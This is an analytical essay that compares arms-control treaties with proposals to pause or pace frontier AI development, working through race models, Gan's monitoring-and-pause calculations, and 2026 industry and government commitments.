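Mines were easy to give up mainly because they seldom decided who won. Slowing the development of stronger AI models could be a much bigger sacrifice, depending on how much a lead matters. Katzke and Futerman set out the conditions required for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work, to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Capability would have to jump very quickly, or other states could build their own systems and keep up. The system would also have to defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent. If AI spreads gradually through armies and economies, losing a few months might matter no more than a shortage of cluster shells.

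Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, examined this speed-up inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to read it.

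The narrower a promise is, the more substitutes it leaves for the activity it rules out. A company that promises not to train a larger model can still improve the ones it has, sell them more widely and work on safety. It would lose little by keeping such a promise, but the promise might not do much to slow AI development.

Allies can do little to make up for restraint by the leaders in AI. British troops in Estonia can hope for an ally's cluster shells, and a country with no leading AI company could similarly forgo building advanced models and buy access to American ones. That access can end suddenly, as when a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. But the United States has nobody to borrow a better model from, and OpenAI is unlikely to lend one to Anthropic.

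Something like stigma does seem to work among American companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that a company racing to lead by example gives its rivals a reason to race, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The hiring pressure probably weakens where companies don't compete for the same staff, so it may hardly affect Chinese developers.

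AI companies can leave an agreement more easily than states can. They can drop a voluntary promise in a day and restart training far sooner than Finland can make a land mine, because they still have their staff, chips and models. But a developer that restarts can't recover the time it lost while paused, whereas a mine that Finland makes in 2028 will work as well as one it might have kept since 2012.

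### A loss that can grow

Suppose computing power at the leading developers grows 2.5-fold a year, and one company, level with its rivals, freezes its own for three months. When it restarts, each rival has 2.5 to the power of 3/12, or about 1.26, times as much, so the company is about 20 per cent behind. If everyone then grows at the old pace, the ratio stays at 1.26 until the company pauses again. After two such pauses it is 1.58, and after four, a year in total, it is 2.5. By contrast, if the Dupuy Institute's estimate is right, an army without mines would suffer 3 per cent more casualties in a war whether it had kept the ban for one year or thirteen.

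This is only an illustration, and it ignores that a company can catch up by copying rivals. It also assumes that a pause stops a company from adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that data centres keep growing during a pause, so a company restarts with the computing power it would have had anyway. In that case, the company loses only research time.

More computing power does not speed up research in proportion, either. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, so a rival with 2.5 times as much would do research only 1.6 times as fast. But Gan also assumes that better models make research faster, by up to tenfold over the period the paper covers. If that is right, a company that pauses late gives up much more progress than one that pauses early.

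### A race to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

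In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it has also raised the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Two bitter rivals, with μ and e both equal to 1, each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The table gives the chance of disaster for this race and three others, worked out from the paper's formulas.

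| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the race is safer with fewer teams, less enmity and a higher μ, which means that skill counts for more relative to cutting corners. Information makes the race more dangerous, because when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. That is awkward for arms control, which depends on information, and for companies that publish figures showing how advanced their models are. But teams in the model can use information only to race, not to check an agreement, though Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as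 a way out of a dangerous race.

The paper does not cover a team that binds itself in advance, but its model can be applied to that case. Suppose one of the two bitter rivals in the first row convincingly commits to full safety. The other no longer has to take as much risk to win, and its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent, while the committed team's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in three. If the rival doesn't believe the promise and stays at 0.5, the committed team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44 per cent. A team that binds itself alone therefore does much better if its rival can check that it is keeping its word.

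The model has one decision and one prize, and nobody can measure e or μ for real companies. It is useful for showing which way each factor pushes, but its percentages are not predictions.

### Would a state rather cheat?

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of those who support a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put their survival first. They argue that a state would have to get past three dangers to win. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres to avoid losing, unless it was unaware of the project or believed it could win the race itself. An AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Whoever did control it could use it to dominate their own country.

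In one analysis, states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so inspections have to deter cheating as well as reassure each state that the other is complying. In a trust dilemma, reassurance is enough because both states want to comply.

Gan treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs for each country before the cost of monitoring:

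| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both hold back | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It holds back while the other advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs in Gan's game include the chance of an AI catastrophe, which Gan puts at 10 per cent if neither country races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. If the risk when one country races were above 34 per cent, a secret advance would be worth less than mutual restraint, and the game would become Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous it is for one country to race alone. Gan calls the national values illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

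Katzke and Futerman seem too optimistic about inspections when they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The companies building the most advanced models now sell them to the public, and in Gan's model the same chips serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. An inspector would find a superintelligence project harder to identify than a half-built battleship.

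### How long a pause could last

Gan imagines a leading country six months ahead of a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, δ, every month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. It therefore needs longer than six months to catch up. If the speed of its own research stays constant, the time is

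ln(1 + u) / δ months

where u is the ratio of copying to its own research when the leader stops. Gan takes the six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and works backwards to find that copying must supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. The 81 per cent therefore follows from the other assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 27 per cent if both countries take part and to 29 per cent if only the leader does, but the leader cannot pause alone for longer than that without being overtaken. These results assume that all danger ends once the first country reaches the most advanced stage. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent, but if the follower carries on after the first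 country reaches that stage, the risk is 79 per cent.

A longer pause requires both countries to stop, and each needs a good enough chance of catching the other in time. If monitoring finds evidence of a secret programme m times a month on average, the chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With the payoffs above, cheating no longer gives an advantage once that chance reaches 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

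When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, a 32 per cent chance of detecting a violation in that time requires a monitoring rate of 0.032 a month. Each country will accept a rate of at most 0.056, since a higher rate would wipe out its benefit from cooperating. The agreement can therefore hold only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

Because data centres keep growing, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries would pay. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both countries during the pause would extend the agreement to 25.5 months.

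The mine ban has no such time limit, since an old mine does not become more tempting as other technology improves. Gan's dates depend heavily on the model's inputs. Computing power in the model doubles every six months, and slower growth should make an agreement last longer. Monitoring costs only money in the model, which leaves out Coe and Vaynman's problem that inspections expose secrets. At a 32 per cent chance of detection, about two in three secret programmes would succeed, so the deal depends on governments judging their odds accurately.

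Gan also assumes that a country loses as soon as the other passes the frozen level. If all that matters is who reaches the final stage first, the leader in the example still gets there first after the pause ends, so a breakout by the follower would not be decisive.

### Chinese developers as holdouts

An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers, much as the INF Treaty left out China's missiles. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the US president had turned down calls for joint work, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei welcomes an incident hotline the two governments set up. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz supports three chip bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

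Chip controls slow a holdout's own research, and protecting American models from copying slows the rest of its progress. Gan's constant-speed formula gives a rough estimate of how long each measure would delay the holdout in catching up with a leader that had stopped. The table starts from a six-month lead and assumes, as Gan does, that halving the chips used for research slows that research by about 29 per cent.

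| Change | Months for the follower to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Half the chips | 14 |
| Copying half as fast | 16 |
| Half the chips and copying half as fast | 20 |
| No copying at all | 30 |

By this calculation, stopping the copying would help the leader most, because the calculation assumes that a follower gets most of its progress by copying. A lack of chips would do more harm to a developer that relied more on its own research. Chips also matter more in a long pause, because growing computing power shortens the time to catch up. In Gan's full model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 from the same starting gap.

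An AI holdout can copy the leader's advances, whereas a state that keeps its mines doesn't depend on its rival having them. Russia's minefields would have been just as deep if Ukraine had laid none. A holdout that copies the leader makes slower progress once the leader stops, so the leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests without falling behind. If the leader races instead, the holdout copies some of each advance, and the leader gains less than it appears to.

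The harder problem is whether China would sign an agreement that kept the chip controls and froze its position behind the United States. Gan assumes that both countries gain equally from a pause. The naval treaties held Japan to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, and Japan left them. A Chinese government that expected to catch up might also leave, or never join.

### What the current proposals contain

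President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised Newsweek's reporting. None of the reported terms limits how capable a model may be, so by the standard of Downs and colleagues the accord is shallow and probably easy to keep.

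The audits in the companies' agreement are the closest thing it has to a treaty inspection. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. The White House is considering binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

OpenAI's proposals would limit the models themselves. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand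 and monitor its models well enough.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI may exceed human capabilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

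Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan argues that a perplexity limit would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

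Navies got around a limit the same way in the 1920s. The 1922 treaty capped total battleship and carrier tonnage but not the number of cruisers, so navies built cruisers until a second treaty limited those too in 1930. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures would be harder to get around than perplexity, but outsiders would need access inside the company to check them.

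Amodei's September 2026 plan starts with that kind of access. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing without waiting for others. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, some of which would need government help to be legal. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. In November he added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

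Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and was preparing to go public. A limit that froze the current ranking of AI companies would benefit Anthropic, as the naval ratios benefited Britain and the United States. That is a reason for someone else to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is unnecessary.

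### Inspections and secrets

METR's October assessment shows how inspections can work when a company has secrets to protect. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts, and describe the evidence it could not discuss.

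The problem is similar to one Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control. METR's role resembles that of the factory sensor that checked missiles under the INF Treaty, with its conclusion serving as the reading. But both governments could understand how the sensor worked, whereas Anthropic's rivals have to trust METR's judgement. That may be enough for customers and regulators, but a rival deciding whether to slow down at the cost of billions of dollars would probably want stronger evidence.

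Exemptions make inspection harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make masks and keep small amounts of toxic chemicals for protective research. An AI pause would presumably exempt safety research, as Gan's does, but safety research may need powerful models and many chips, just as capability research does. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme inside a pharmaceutical organisation. To prevent something similar, inspectors would need to see what the chips were being used for.

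An AI Futures Project scenario, which Gan calls Plan A, has many of the features of an arms control treaty. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or a bigger reward for cooperating.

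### Conditions, thresholds and exits

The treaties on mines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons took effect once any 40, 30 and 65 states respectively had ratified them. This rule would suit AI poorly, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and an agreement that left one out might achieve little. Naming the members that must join solves that problem but gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it, and it has still not taken effect.

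With a conditional commitment, states can make an agreement without a holdout and still respond to what it does. The naval agreement that held new American battleships to 35,000 tons until 1938 had an escalator clause. The clause let members build bigger ships if an outsider did, provided they first notified and consulted one another. When Japan refused to say what it was building, the United States, Britain and France raised the limit to 45,000 tons but did not abandon it.

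OpenAI's clause about rivals serves a similar purpose, but OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's release justifies lowering its requirements, and the clause sets no fixed limit on how far it can lower them. AI companies could copy the naval version by agreeing beforehand which actions by a holdout would change the limits, who would confirm those actions, and how far the limits would then move.

A promise that takes effect only when the necessary rivals have signed would also help companies that want to slow down but fear being the only one. In Gan's game, both countries may race even when monitoring is good enough to support a deal, because each expects the other to race. Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Amodei's seems to specify which companies would have to join before its limits took effect.

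A notice period matters less for AI than for mines. If a company leaves openly, its rivals know at once and can restart within days, so secret departures are more dangerous. Three months' notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, would still give governments time to respond. But a company whose rival had already started cheating could fall another 20 per cent behind before it was free to leave, assuming 2.5-fold growth.

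The mine ban does not let a member at war leave until the war ends. An equivalent AI agreement would forbid a company to leave while a rival was pulling ahead. Few companies would accept that without an escalator clause, and the European withdrawals from the ban suggest that those that did would leave as soon as they saw a threat.
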